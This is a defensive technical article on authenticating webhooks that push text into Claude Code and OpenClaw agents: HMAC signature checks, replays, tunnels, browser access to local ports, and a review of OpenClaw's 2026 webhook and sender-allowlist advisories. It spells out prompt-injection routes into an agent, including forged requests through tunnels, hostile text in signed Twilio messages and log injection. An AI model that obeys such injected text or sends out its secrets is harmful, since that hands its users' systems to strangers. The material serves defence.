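`validSignature` stands for the provider's signature check, which must run before the receiver sends the notification, because the receiver can't retract the text once Claude Code has it. The receiver has no `/events` path and returns a 404 error for any path it doesn't handle.

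The receiver should also leave out the `claude/channel/permission` capability, so that Claude Code doesn't send it approval prompts or accept its answers to them. It doesn't need a reply tool either, since GitHub does nothing with the agent's replies. Without that tool, an attacker who got past the signature check couldn't get replies back through the receiver.

A developer who wants to approve tool calls from a phone can run a separate chat channel in the same session, with only their own account on its allowlist. Build failures then arrive through the webhook receiver and approvals through the chat app, so someone who obtains the webhook secret can't use it to approve commands.

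### Which programs may push events

Of Claude Code's controls over channels, only the sender allowlist filters messages by who sent them. Three others determine which programs may push events into a session, and these are easy to mistake for protection against strangers.

| Control | Who sets it | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| `--channels` | The user, each time Claude Code starts | Which channels may push events into this session |
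| Plugin allowlist | Anthropic, or an organisation's administrator through `allowedChannelPlugins` | Which channel plugins can register |
| `channelsEnabled` | The organisation | Whether any channel can deliver messages |
| Sender allowlist | The user, if the channel has one | Whose messages the channel passes on |

A home-made receiver isn't on the plugin allowlist, so the developer has to start Claude Code with `--dangerously-load-development-channels server:webhook` and accept a full-screen warning. The flag exempts only that receiver from the allowlist and doesn't override the organisation's switch. Claude Code ignores the flag in non-interactive mode, so the developer has to keep an interactive session open to run the receiver overnight.

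An empty plugin allowlist blocks every plugin passed to `--channels`, but an employee can still load a home-made receiver with the development flag. Administrators can block both by leaving `channelsEnabled` off. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, it is off until an owner enables it. Organisations that use API keys from Anthropic's Console have channels on by default, unless they deploy centrally managed settings. Individual plans have no organisation switch.

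None of these controls closes port 8788. Claude Code starts every server in its MCP configuration, whether or not the user has enabled it as a channel. If the developer restarts without the development flag, the receiver still listens on the port and returns "ok" to every request, but Claude Code discards the events. If the tunnel is still open, the next restart with the flag makes the session reachable again.

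### Web pages that reach local ports

A developer can have a similar problem without opening a tunnel. Websites the developer visits run scripts locally in the browser, and those scripts can try to connect to a port on 127.0.0.1.

In February 2026, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* described ClawJacked, an attack in which a script on a malicious web page could take control of the OpenClaw gateway on a visitor's computer. The script connected to the gateway through a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection that browsers at the time let a page open to a local port without asking the user. The gateway required a password, but the script could guess it.

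*Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) attributes this to three weaknesses. The gateway checked which website a connection came from only when the connecting program identified itself as one of OpenClaw's web interfaces, so the script identified itself as the command-line tool. The gateway's limit of ten password attempts a minute didn't apply to connections from the same computer. The gateway also approved new devices on that computer without asking the user.

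In Luz's tests, the script made more than 300 guesses a second, enough to try a list of 10,000 passwords in about half a minute. The attack depended on a password weak enough to guess, although Oasis Security says that any website could take over the agent. A long random token, the gateway's other login method, would have withstood the guessing. OpenClaw's developers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within a day of the report.

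The minimal webhook receiver is an easier target because it has no password. Browsers normally stop a web page from reading another site's reply, but they still let the page send many simple requests, and one request is enough to put text into the session. Until browsers began to restrict local connections, a page could have posted to port 8788 without the developer noticing.

Most major browsers now ask the user for permission before a public website connects to the user's computer or local network. They follow *Local Network Access*, a draft specification from WICG, a group in which browser makers develop new web features. Chrome introduced the prompt for ordinary requests in October 2025 and extended it to WebSockets in version 147, according to Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026). QZ, whose printing software receives jobs from websites over WebSockets, says that release began on 7 April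 2026. The prompt tells the user that a site wants to "Access other apps and services on this device".

Firefox turned on its restrictions for all users in version 153 on 21 July 2026, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026). It extended them to WebSockets in version 154, according to smayya, in *[LNA] Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, an entry in Mozilla's bug tracker. MDN's *Firefox 154 release notes for developers* (2026) dates that version to 18 August.

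Safari was further behind. In July, Gower (2026), in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*, was still adding the basic check to Safari's browser engine, and there was no permission prompt yet. But Safari already blocked encrypted pages from opening unencrypted WebSockets like the one ClawJacked used.

A permission prompt helps only if the user refuses the sites that shouldn't have access. Some legitimate sites also connect to local programs, so users may get used to clicking "allow".

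The prompts also don't cover navigation of the whole tab to a new address. MDN's *Local network access* includes pages loaded inside a frame in its list of request types, but not whole-tab navigation. The WICG draft confirms that Chromium doesn't yet restrict such navigation, and notes that attackers can use it to send forged requests. A malicious page could automatically submit a form to `http://127.0.0.1:8788`. The browser would leave the page and post the form's text to the receiver, which in the minimal example would forward it to the agent. The developer might notice a tab containing only the word "ok", but by then the text would be in the session.

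The `X-Sender` check would stop this attack because a web form can't set that header, but it doesn't stop someone using the tunnel. A signature check stops both, as long as the attacker doesn't have the secret.

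## Signed requests from GitHub, Stripe and Twilio

The developer's receiver can distinguish GitHub's requests from anyone else's only once `validSignature` contains a real check. GitHub, Stripe (a payments company) and Twilio (which connects programs to phone calls and text messages) all sign their webhooks with a code called an HMAC, but the code covers different parts of the request for each provider, so the check has to compute something different for each.

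### A code that needs a secret

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a value of fixed length, 32 bytes in this case. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different value. A hash alone says nothing about the sender, because anyone can compute it. An HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) adds a secret key that only the sender and the receiver should have:

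```
HMAC(K, m) = H( (K′ ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K′ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )
```

Here H is the hash function, m is the message, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive or. K′ is the key, padded with zeros to 64 bytes for both SHA-1 and SHA-256. ipad and opad are the hexadecimal bytes 36 and 5c, each repeated to fill 64 bytes.

Hashing twice prevents an attack on the simpler design, which hashes the key followed by the message once. If that design uses SHA-256, someone who has the code for one message can compute a valid code for a longer message that begins with it, without knowing the key.

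### What each provider signs

```
GitHub   "sha256=" + hex( HMAC-SHA256( secret, body ) )
Stripe   hex( HMAC-SHA256( secret, timestamp + "." + body ) )
Twilio   base64( HMAC-SHA1( auth token, URL + sorted parameters ) )
```

GitHub's scheme is the simplest. According to *Validating webhook deliveries*, GitHub sends the signature in the `X-Hub-Signature-256` header. It also sends a SHA-1 version in the older `X-Hub-Signature` header for receivers that haven't been updated.

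Stripe puts a timestamp and one or more signatures in the `Stripe-Signature` header. The timestamp follows `t=` and each signature follows `v1=`. Test events also include a fake signature labelled `v0`. Receivers should ignore signatures with any label other than `v1`, so that an attacker can't get a request accepted under a weaker scheme.

Twilio signs the address as well as the data. Twilio's *Security* explains that the signed text starts with the full webhook address, including any query string. If the request is a form, Twilio sorts the fields by name and appends each name and value with nothing in between. For a caller who has pressed 1234, the text looks like this:

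```
https://example.com/myapp.php?foo=1&bar=2CallSidCA1234567890ABCDE
Caller+14158675310Digits1234From+14158675310To+18005551212
```

Because the signed text has no separators, two different forms can produce the same text. `Digits1234From+14158675310` could come from two fields, `Digits` and `From`, or from a single `Digits` field with the value `1234From+14158675310`. Someone who had captured a valid request could therefore regroup its characters into different fields without breaking the signature, though they couldn't change any of the characters.

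When the body is JSON, Twilio adds the body's SHA-256 hash to the URL as a query parameter named `bodySHA256`, then signs the URL. The receiver has to check both the signature and the hash, because if it checked only the signature, an attacker could reuse a captured URL and signature with a different body.

SHA-1 has a poor reputation because researchers can construct two files with the same hash. Twilio points out that this attack doesn't work against HMAC-SHA1, since the attacker would need the key to compute the hashes.

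Twilio's signing key is a bigger concern because by default it is the account's auth token, which also gives access to Twilio's API. The receiver needs the token to check signatures, and an agent with a shell on the same laptop can probably read whatever the receiver can. One successful prompt injection could then give an attacker control of the whole Twilio account, whereas a stolen GitHub webhook secret only lets an attacker forge webhooks.

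Twilio's *Sign webhooks with shared keys* describes an alternative that signs with a separate key and can use HMAC-SHA256. This method was in public beta in September 2026, and Twilio's *Secure webhooks* now lists it as the preferred method for production. Twilio names the shared key in the `X-Twilio-Webhooks-Signature-Settings` header, but the September documentation gives a different header name, so a developer should check the headers of a received request.

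### A worked example with GitHub's test values

GitHub publishes a secret, a body and the correct result, so that developers can test their code:

- secret: `It's a Secret to Everybody`
- body: `Hello, World!`

The secret is 26 bytes long, so the calculation adds 38 zero bytes to reach 64. It combines the padded key with ipad, appends the 13 bytes of the body, and hashes the resulting 77 bytes. It then combines the padded key with opad, appends the 32-byte result of the first hash, and hashes those 96 bytes. The final 32 bytes, written as 64 hexadecimal digits, are:

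```
757107ea0eb2509fc211221cce984b8a37570b6d7586c22c46f4379c8b043e17
```

With `sha256=` in front, this is what GitHub would send in the header. On most Macs and Linux machines the developer can reproduce it with one command:

```sh
printf '%s' 'Hello, World!' | openssl dgst -sha256 -hmac "It's a Secret to Everybody"
```

Using `echo` instead of `printf` gives a different code because `echo` adds a line break to the end of the body. The developer should also try a wrong signature and a missing one, since a function that always returns "valid" would pass GitHub's test.

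### The order of the checks

A receiver should handle each request in this order:

1. Refuse a body above a size limit.
2. Read the body as raw bytes.
3. Recompute the signature from those bytes and the stored secret.
4. Compare the two signatures in constant time.
5. If the provider signs a timestamp, reject old requests.
6. Reject a delivery that has already arrived.
7. Parse the body and pass the event on.

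The size limit comes first because the receiver has to read the whole body before it can check the signature. With no limit, a stranger could fill the laptop's memory without a valid signature. GitHub's maximum is 25 MB, but a notice about one build is much smaller, so a limit of 1 MB is probably generous. The receiver should count the bytes as they arrive, because a sender can omit the Content-Length header.

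Reading raw bytes matters because many web frameworks parse JSON automatically and keep only the parsed result. Turning that result back into text can change the spacing or write `1.0` as `1`, and the signature check then fails on a genuine request. Rejecting genuine requests isn't dangerous in itself, but a developer who can't find the cause may remove the check.

For GitHub, steps 3 and 4 look like this:

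```ts
import { createHmac, timingSafeEqual } from 'node:crypto'

const secret = process.env.WEBHOOK_SECRET
if (!secret) throw new Error('WEBHOOK_SECRET is not set')

const validSignature = (body: Buffer, headers: Headers) => {
  const code = createHmac('sha256', secret).update(body).digest('hex')
  const expected = Buffer.from('sha256=' + code)
  const received = Buffer.from(headers.get('x-hub-signature-256') ?? '')
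  return received.length === expected.length
    && timingSafeEqual(received, expected)
}
```

The body here is a buffer of bytes, so the receiver should read it with `Buffer.from(await req.arrayBuffer())` instead of `req.text()`. The program won't start without a secret, because anyone can compute an HMAC with an empty key. It also treats a missing signature as invalid. GitHub omits the signature header if the webhook has no secret, and a receiver that checked signatures only when they were present would accept forged requests without one.

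GitHub tells developers never to compare signatures with a plain `==`. It can stop at the first character that differs, so a guess with more correct characters at the start takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who could measure the difference could find the signature for a forged body one character at a time. This would take at most 16 × 64 = 1,024 guesses, each repeated many times to average out the noise, instead of up to 2^256. A constant-time comparison takes the same time wherever the signatures differ. Through a tunnel, network delays would usually hide such small differences, so the attack is unlikely to work, but preventing it takes one function call.

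Parsing comes last so that the parser, which is much more complicated than the signature check, never processes data from an unverified sender. A comment in an older copy of Stripe's Ruby library recommends the same order. However, the first Ruby example in Stripe's current guide parses the body before checking the signature. If the check fails, the code prints a warning and sets an error status, but then continues with the parsed event, which may be forged, and finally reports success. The lines that would act on a payment are commented out, so the example is harmless unless someone copies it and fills them in. A later example on the same page returns as soon as the check fails.

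### Replays

In a replay, an attacker captures a signed request and sends it again. HTTPS makes capture difficult between the provider and the tunnel service, so an attacker is more likely to get the request from the tunnel service or from a log that stores whole requests. Replaying an old build failure would make the developer's agent work on a bug that somebody has already fixed. This wastes time and money but is less serious than a forged message, because the attacker can't write the message.

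Of the three schemes, only Stripe's limits replays by itself. Its signature covers the timestamp, so an attacker can't update the timestamp, and Stripe's libraries reject requests more than five minutes old by default. Setting this tolerance to 0 turns the age check off instead of making it stricter. The laptop's clock also has to be accurate. Svix, which sells webhook infrastructure, reports in *Timestamp tolerance* that timestamp errors come far more often from a drifting clock than from an attack.

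Stripe retries failed deliveries for up to three days, so a laptop that has been asleep can still receive the events it missed. Each attempt has a new timestamp and signature. The receiver should check the timestamp's age when a request arrives, before queueing it, because a request that waited ten minutes in a queue would look too old.

A request replayed within Stripe's five-minute window still passes verification, so even a Stripe receiver needs to record which events it has accepted. Stripe recommends logging event IDs, which also catches events that Stripe delivers twice. The ID is in the body, so the receiver has to parse the body before checking it.

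GitHub doesn't include a timestamp in the data it signs, so a captured request stays valid until the developer changes the secret. GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* suggests using the `X-GitHub-Delivery` header, a unique identifier, to recognise repeats. This catches an exact copy, but the signature covers only the body, so an attacker can replace the identifier and the signature will still match.

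Remembering the signature is more reliable, because the same body and secret always give the same signature, and an attacker can't alter the body without invalidating it. The receiver should store the signature it computed itself, not the header text, which an attacker might be able to rewrite in an equivalent form. Notices for different builds contain different run numbers and times, so their signatures differ too.

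The record has to be on disk because Claude Code restarts the receiver every session, which would erase a list kept in memory. Each code takes 32 bytes, so a hundred builds a day would add about 1.2 MB a year.

A receiver that records deliveries to block repeats will also reject a repeat the developer wants. A redelivery requested from GitHub keeps the original identifier and, if the body is unchanged, the same signature. If Claude Code discarded the first event because the channel wasn't enabled, the receiver would still have recorded it and would reject the redelivery. The developer would then have to delete the entry from the record before asking GitHub to resend.

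Twilio's signature formula doesn't include a timestamp either, but the receiver can again detect replays by storing each computed signature. A call's `CallSid` is less suitable for this because Twilio can send several webhooks about one call.

### Why Twilio's check fails behind a tunnel

The developer might also want to text the agent from a phone and give Twilio the address `https://example.ngrok.app/sms`. Twilio includes that address in the data it signs. The tunnel service decrypts the request, and the tunnel client passes it to the receiver over plain HTTP. The receiver's framework may then report the request's address as `http://example.ngrok.app/sms`, or even `http://127.0.0.1:8788/sms`. If the receiver checks the signature using either of those addresses, it computes a different signature and rejects a genuine message. GitHub's and Stripe's signatures don't cover the address, so they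 aren't affected.

Twilio's troubleshooting guide lists two common mistakes in the URL, using `http` instead of `https` and leaving out the path. It recommends taking the scheme from `X-Forwarded-Proto`, a header in which a proxy records the scheme of the original request. Putting the full public URL in the receiver's configuration is simpler and doesn't rely on headers that a caller might influence. However, if the tunnel gets a new name after every restart, the URL must be updated each time, both at Twilio and in the receiver.

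Smaller differences also break the signature:

- A web server may add a slash to the end of the address.
- Some frameworks trim spaces from form fields. Laravel does this by default, so a text message that ends in a space will fail.
- For voice webhooks over HTTPS, Twilio removes the port number from the address before signing. For text messages it keeps the port.
- Twilio sometimes adds fields without notice, so a receiver with a fixed list of fields will eventually start rejecting genuine requests.

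Twilio recommends its own libraries for these reasons, but the developer still has to give them the right address. Some developers get around this by accepting requests that fail the signature check, as OpenClaw's voice-call plugin did in a compatibility option for ngrok. The check is also easy to leave out. Twilio's *Develop webhooks locally using Cloudflared Tunnel* (2022) connects a Twilio phone number to a program on the reader's computer and never checks a signature. The program only serves a fixed file, so an attacker would gain nothing by forging a request, but the same set-up in front of an agent would let anyone with the address send the agent messages.

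Signing the address prevents a request captured at one address from verifying at another. GitHub's signature doesn't cover the address, so the developer should give each webhook a different secret. Stripe automatically creates a different secret for each webhook endpoint.

### Filtering by network address

An address allowlist accepts connections only from listed network addresses. Stripe publishes the addresses it sends webhooks from and recommends using the list together with the signature check. GitHub also publishes its ranges but doesn't recommend filtering by them, because they change from time to time. Twilio has no fixed range, so its addresses can't be listed.

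A developer who uses GitHub's list anyway should allow only the webhook ranges, which are under `hooks`. The list also includes the addresses of GitHub's hosted build machines, which run users' code on shared infrastructure. If the filter admitted those addresses, a stranger could run a build job that posts text to the developer's tunnel.

An IP address filter doesn't work at the receiver, because every request through the tunnel comes from the local tunnel client and the connecting address is always 127.0.0.1. A filter that accepts only GitHub's ranges would therefore block every request. Accepting local addresses would let everyone in. For example, myk-org's *Security Configuration*, the documentation of a small open-source webhook project, describes a check that allows only private and local addresses to reach part of its log viewer. This check keeps outsiders away on a server with a direct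 connection, but it would let all visitors through if the server were behind a tunnel client on the same machine.

Many proxies report the visitor's real address in the `X-Forwarded-For` header. A caller can send that header too, so checking it on the receiver requires knowing exactly how the tunnel service handles an existing value. Filtering at the tunnel's public end is safer because the service has the address of the real connection there. ngrok offers this, although Wang and colleagues found very few sites using it.

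ngrok can also check GitHub's signature at its public end, which stops forged requests before they reach the laptop. The receiver should still do its own check, because a web page in the developer's browser can post to port 8788 without going through ngrok.

### Bearer tokens and client certificates

Some services put a password or a long random string in a header of each request, and the receiver compares it with a stored copy. Such a string is called a bearer token because anyone who has it can use it. It is easier to implement than a signature, and it still works when a proxy changes the body or the address.

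The weakness is that each request contains the secret. Anyone who sees one request, including a tunnel service that decrypts the traffic, can then send any text they like, whereas someone who sees a signed request can only resend it.

HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-09* (2026) reports that between September 2025 and January 2026 a GitHub bug put the webhook secret into a header of some deliveries. The secret was encoded in base64, which anyone can reverse, so anyone who read such a request could sign forged ones from then on. GitHub fixed the bug on 26 January and began notifying the owners of affected webhooks in April. According to CircleCI's *GitHub Webhook Secret Exposure*, only the receiving end could see the secrets, and GitHub had no evidence that anyone intercepted them. With an ordinary ngrok or Cloudflare tunnel, however, the receiving end includes the tunnel service. A developer whose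 webhook was affected should change the secret and, as HashiCorp advises, search proxy logs for the header `X-Github-Encoded-Secret`.

Twilio can authenticate itself with a username and password or with OAuth 2.0, where it first fetches a token from a server the customer chooses. Twilio's *Webhooks configuration API FAQs* warns that neither replaces the signature, because the signature proves that nobody altered the request, while authentication proves that Twilio may call the address. But the signature is an HMAC, which also authenticates the sender because a forger can't produce it without the key. Using both still means that customers don't depend on a single secret. With OAuth, however, Twilio drops the webhook if the token server doesn't answer after two retries.

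Mutual TLS avoids sending any secret. The sender, and not just the server as in ordinary TLS, presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. This check has to happen where the encryption ends. For ordinary ngrok and Cloudflare tunnels that is at the tunnel service, so the laptop would have to rely on the service's check. The three providers' webhook guides don't describe client certificates, so mutual TLS is mainly an option for webhooks from a company's own systems.

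### Who signed it and who wrote it

A valid signature proves that someone who had the secret signed these exact bytes. Usually that is the provider, but an HMAC uses the same key for signing and checking, so anything that can check a signature can also forge one. On the developer's laptop, this includes the receiver and probably the agent, if it can read the file or setting that contains the secret. If hostile text gets the agent to send the secret to an attacker, the attacker can post signed messages until the developer replaces the secret.

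A valid signature doesn't show who wrote the text, as with the outsider's failing test. The problem is even greater with Twilio, because anyone who knows the phone number can send it a text message. Twilio then signs and delivers the message, and the signature is valid whatever instructions the message contains for the agent.

Stripe's data can contain text written by strangers too, such as a name that a customer typed at checkout. For most new integrations, Stripe recommends "thin" events, which identify what changed and leave the receiver to fetch the details from Stripe. This keeps most of the customer's text out of the webhook, but the agent still receives that text if it looks up the customer's record.

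## OpenClaw's webhook checks and sender lists

A signature check protects the agent only if the receiver applies it to every request. OpenClaw, the self-hosted assistant whose exposed gateways drew attackers in January 2026, takes messages from more than a dozen chat and phone services. Its developers publish advisories about the flaws that researchers report, and the public record of these flaws shows many ways in which receivers failed to check every request.

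*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how a message reaches the agent. Each platform has its own adapter, which either fetches messages or receives them by webhook. The adapter checks the sender against an allowlist, chooses a session, and passes the message to the gateway, which queues it for the agent. A forged message can get through if the adapter doesn't verify that the platform sent the request, and a message from someone not on the allowlist can get through if the adapter misidentifies the sender. Both problems occurred repeatedly in early 2026.

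### How a tunnel made strangers look local

BlueBubbles runs on a Mac and gives other software access to iMessage. OpenClaw's optional BlueBubbles plugin receives messages from it by webhook, and the user can set a password that each request should include. OSV's *GHSA-xc7w-v5x6-cc87* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw (CVE-2026-29613) that let requests in without the password.

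The plugin's webhook handler accepted a request without checking its password if the connection came from a loopback address (127.0.0.1, ::1, or ::ffff:127.0.0.1, the IPv6 form of the first). The exception was presumably meant for people who run BlueBubbles and OpenClaw on the same Mac. Without a proxy, this address check is fairly sound, because a remote computer can't normally open a connection from 127.0.0.1.

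A tunnel defeats it as follows:

1. The user opens a tunnel to the gateway's port so that BlueBubbles can reach it from another machine.
2. A stranger posts a made-up message to the tunnel's public address, on the path of the BlueBubbles webhook, with no password.
3. The tunnel service forwards the request to the tunnel client on the user's computer.
4. The client opens its own connection to the gateway, which comes from 127.0.0.1.
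5. The handler finds a loopback address and skips the password.
6. The agent receives the stranger's text as an iMessage.

The handler read the connection's address correctly, but that address belonged to the tunnel client rather than to whoever sent the request. According to the advisory, this happens with ngrok, Cloudflare Tunnel, Tailscale Serve and Funnel, and the web server nginx, and an attacker could use it to inject arbitrary message and reaction events. The sender's identity comes from the event itself, so an attacker who knew the owner's phone number could probably have posed as the owner and passed the sender allowlist as well.

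The first advisory reports that OpenClaw's developers removed the loopback exception in version 2026.2.12. OSV's *GHSA-pchc-86f6-8758* (2026) covers the same exception under a second number, CVE-2026-26316, and gives 2026.2.13 as the first safe version. It adds that an attacker could succeed without a tunnel by tricking another program on the machine into sending the request, since that request would also come from a loopback address.

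After the first fix, the developers added a rule that treated any request with forwarded headers as coming through a proxy and required a password for it. But a proxy doesn't have to add those headers, and a request without them can look local. GCVE's *GHSA-5MX2-2MGW-X8RM* (2026) reports that versions up to 2026.2.19-2 could still accept events without authentication if the user had never set a password. The fix, planned for 2026.2.21, requires the configured password in every request, including those that look local, and makes OpenClaw reject any configuration that has a BlueBubbles server address but no password. The flaw probably exposed few people, because the normal set-up already asked for a password.

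The severity ratings are a poor guide to the loopback flaw. On version 3 of CVSS, the usual 0-to-10 scale, one of the two advisories rates it 5.9 and the other 7.5. The ratings differ only in attack complexity, apparently because one treats the need for a proxy as an obstacle and the other doesn't. On version 4, the flaw scores 8.2. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), in the US government's vulnerability database, the company that supplied the rating first classed the harm as loss of confidentiality, then changed it to loss of integrity a day later. A developer who already has a tunnel open should go by the higher scores, since the need for a proxy is no longer an obstacle.

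The BlueBubbles password is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it. Callers can send it in the URL as `?password=`, and URLs often end up in logs. GitLab's *GHSA-xq8g-hgh6-87hv* (2026) also reports that the handler didn't limit how often a caller could guess. A long random password makes guessing impractical, but it doesn't help if the password is in a proxy's log.

### Forwarded headers in the voice-call plugin

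OpenClaw's voice-call plugin connects the agent to the phone network through a telephony provider, either Twilio or Telnyx. Twilio's signature covers the webhook's public address, so genuine requests that arrive through ngrok can fail the plugin's signature check. To work around this, the plugin had an option, `tunnel.allowNgrokFreeTierLoopbackBypass`, that accepted requests without a valid signature if they came from a loopback address. Every request forwarded by an ngrok client on the same machine comes from a loopback address, so when the option was on, anyone who had the tunnel's address could send forged call events.

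According to OSV's *GHSA-c37p-4qqg-3p76* (2026), this flaw, CVE-2026-29606, was exploitable only if the user had enabled the plugin, turned on the option, and made the webhook reachable, typically through a public ngrok address during development. An attacker could then send the plugin false events or flood it with requests. Suwansathit and colleagues report that the option's documentation described it as "less secure". This understated the risk, because the option left no signature check on requests through the tunnel.

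The fix kept the option's name and changed its effect. The plugin now uses forwarded headers from a loopback connection to rebuild the address that Twilio signed, and then checks the signature as usual. For a call that arrives through ngrok, the reconstruction looks roughly like this:

```
connection from      127.0.0.1
X-Forwarded-Proto    https
X-Forwarded-Host     example.ngrok.app
path                 /voice
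address to check     https://example.ngrok.app/voice
```

A caller may also be able to set these headers, but gains little by it. A false host produces a different address, so the signature no longer matches, and the caller can't compute a new one without Twilio's auth token. However, if the tunnel passes the caller's headers on unchanged, someone who captured a request that Twilio signed for another host, with the same token and path, could name that host in the header and get the old request accepted. Setting a fixed public address in the configuration prevents this.

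CVE-2026-28465 is an earlier flaw in the same plugin. According to the advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin*, some installations before version 2026.2.3 verified requests using information from `Forwarded` or `X-Forwarded-*` headers without checking that a trusted proxy had written them. If the proxy didn't overwrite the caller's own headers, an outsider could influence verification and get false events accepted.

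The advisory includes no example attack, but it recommends limiting any loopback-only exception to local development. This suggests one possible attack, in which the caller adds a header that makes the request look local and the plugin applies the exception. If a header decides whether the plugin checks the signature at all, the caller can turn the check off. In the repaired ngrok option, a false header makes the signature check fail.

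The plugin now ignores forwarded headers unless the user has listed the proxy as trusted. People who can't upgrade should have the proxy strip these headers from incoming requests. The plugin's old package, `@clawdbot/voice-call`, has no fixed release, so anyone still using it has to move to the new one.

### Handlers that accepted requests when a secret was missing

Telegram authenticates its webhooks with a shared secret. The bot's owner chooses the secret when registering the webhook, and Telegram includes it in a header of every request. GCVE's *GHSA-MP5H-M6QJ-6292* (2026) reports that OpenClaw versions up to 2026.1.30 could accept any request at the Telegram webhook if the user had not set a secret (CVE-2026-25474).

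Telegram puts the sender's account number in a field called `message.from.id`, and OpenClaw compares that field with the sender allowlist. A stranger who could write the whole request could pose as the owner by filling in the owner's number. Telegram account numbers aren't secret, since any bot that receives a message from a person also receives their number. Even a correct allowlist could let the stranger in, because it relies on Telegram having filled in the field.

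GitLab's *CVE-2026-28454* (2026) describes what seems to be the same flaw under another number, and says that an attacker might bypass the sender allowlist and run privileged bot commands. OSV's *CVE-2026-28454* (2026) lists every version before 2026.2.2 as affected, one release more than the other advisory. Tenable's *CVE-2026-28454* rates the flaw critical, while the other advisory rates it high. Upgrading to 2026.2.2 avoids the affected versions listed in either advisory.

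OpenClaw now rejects a configuration that has a Telegram webhook address but no secret, and it won't start the listener if the secret is empty. The listener also now uses the loopback address by default, but this doesn't block requests that arrive through a tunnel. GitLab lists a separate flaw in which OpenClaw could overlook the secret for an individual Telegram account, so a user could have set a secret and still had no check.

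The Telnyx handler had the same fault. Telnyx signs its webhooks with a private key, and the user copies the matching public key into the setting `telnyx.publicKey`. Someone who steals the public key from the laptop can't forge webhooks with it, as they could with an HMAC secret. But according to GitLab, if the setting was blank, the handler could accept unsigned requests, so anyone could forge Telnyx events.

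Several handlers also read the whole body into memory without a strict limit on its size or on how long it can take to arrive. Both limits are needed, because a sender can keep the connection busy by delivering even a small body a few bytes at a time. Where the secret is in a header, as with Telegram, the handler can reject a request without the right secret before reading any of the body. To check a signature over the body, it has to read the whole body first.

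Before version 2026.2.13, the gateway copied the `Origin` and `User-Agent` headers of some failed connections into its log, with no limit on length. A stranger with no password could therefore write text into the log. If the user later asked an agent to find out why connections were failing, the agent would read that text.

The webhook flaws with CVE numbers compare as follows:

| CVE | Component | Affected versions | Condition | CVSS score or rating |
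|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-29613 | BlueBubbles | before 2026.2.12 | Webhook behind a proxy or tunnel | 5.9 (v3), 8.2 (v4) |
| CVE-2026-26316 | BlueBubbles | before 2026.2.13 | As above, or a request sent from the machine itself | 7.5 (v3) |
| CVE-2026-32896 | BlueBubbles | up to 2026.2.19-2 | No password set | Moderate |
| CVE-2026-29606 | Voice calls (Twilio) | up to 2026.2.13 | ngrok option turned on | 6.5 (v3), 6.3 (v4) |
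| CVE-2026-28465 | Voice calls | before 2026.2.3 | Proxy passes on the caller's forwarded headers | – |
| CVE-2026-25474 | Telegram webhook mode | up to 2026.1.30 | No secret set | High |
| CVE-2026-28454 | Telegram webhook mode | before 2026.2.2 | No secret set | Critical |

None of these components is on by default, so the number of people at risk was much smaller than the number of OpenClaw installations that scanners counted. Neither the advisories nor NVD's *CVE-2026-29606 Detail* and *CVE-2026-25474 Detail* report any real attacks that used these flaws. That is mildly reassuring at best, because a forged message that the handler accepts looks much like a genuine one in the log, and a victim might not know there was anything to report.

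### What the count of 470 advisories can show

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University collected 470 OpenClaw security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 and sorted them by the part of the system at fault. Of these, 119 (25.3%) concerned the point where messages from other platforms enter. Only the gateway's connection interface had more, with 121.

The study also examines 35 advisories about incoming messages. It attributes 13 to sender allowlists that an attacker could bypass and 10 to failures of webhook authentication. In the other 12, an adapter leaked credentials or passed injected content to the agent. These 35 come from a February snapshot of 190 advisories, while the 119 come from the full April set. The breakdown covers only the 35, and the 84 added by April may have had a different mix.

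One flaw can have more than one advisory. The BlueBubbles loopback exception has two, and the missing Telegram secret seems to have two as well. The number of advisories rose from 190 to 470 in about two months, but OpenClaw had suddenly become famous. The study attributes much of the later growth to a better reporting process and a wider group of researchers, so the rise does not mean that the code was getting worse.

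The study covers 15 platforms, and Suwansathit and colleagues say the same mistakes kept recurring because the developers of each adapter wrote their own checks. They recommend one shared function to identify senders and another to verify webhooks, with a common set of tests that every adapter must pass. They argue that the function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 allowlist bypasses.

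A shared function would probably have helped, and the last BlueBubbles fix did move part of the matching into shared code. But "all 13" is too strong a claim. The Telegram adapter's developers deliberately allowed usernames and wrote a test to make sure they worked. If they had also written the shared function, it might have accepted usernames on every platform.

The study also oversimplifies the webhook fixes by saying they made HMAC-SHA256 checks unconditional. The BlueBubbles and Telegram fixes require a shared secret and don't use HMAC, and Twilio's standard signature uses SHA-1. The study is right that many of the fixes mostly removed code. The loopback exception and the username match were added for the user's convenience, and removing them made the adapters safer.

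### Why a sender allowlist needs permanent account IDs

Every Telegram account has a permanent number. It can also have a username, such as `@alice`, which its owner may change or give up. Older versions of OpenClaw accepted either one in the sender allowlist. In simplified form, the check was:

```ts
if (list.includes(sender.id)) return true
if (list.includes(sender.username)) return true
return false
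```

Suppose the developer in the running example adds a colleague's username, `@alice`, to the sender list. If Alice later changes her username and a stranger registers the old one, the stranger can give instructions to the agent in Alice's place. Even a perfect webhook check would let the stranger's messages through, because they are genuine Telegram requests that correctly name `@alice` as the sender.

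Suwansathit and colleagues found an easier version of the attack in the adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a self-hosted chat service. The adapter compared the allowlist with display names as well as permanent IDs. Any Nextcloud user can change their display name to "alice" at any time, whereas an attacker on Telegram has to wait until the username is free. However, the Nextcloud attacker needs an account that can message the agent, while anyone can open a Telegram account. The researchers also found the same kind of mistake in the adapters for Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and others. For instance, Google Chat's allowlist could match email addresses, and an employer may give a former employee's address to someone new.

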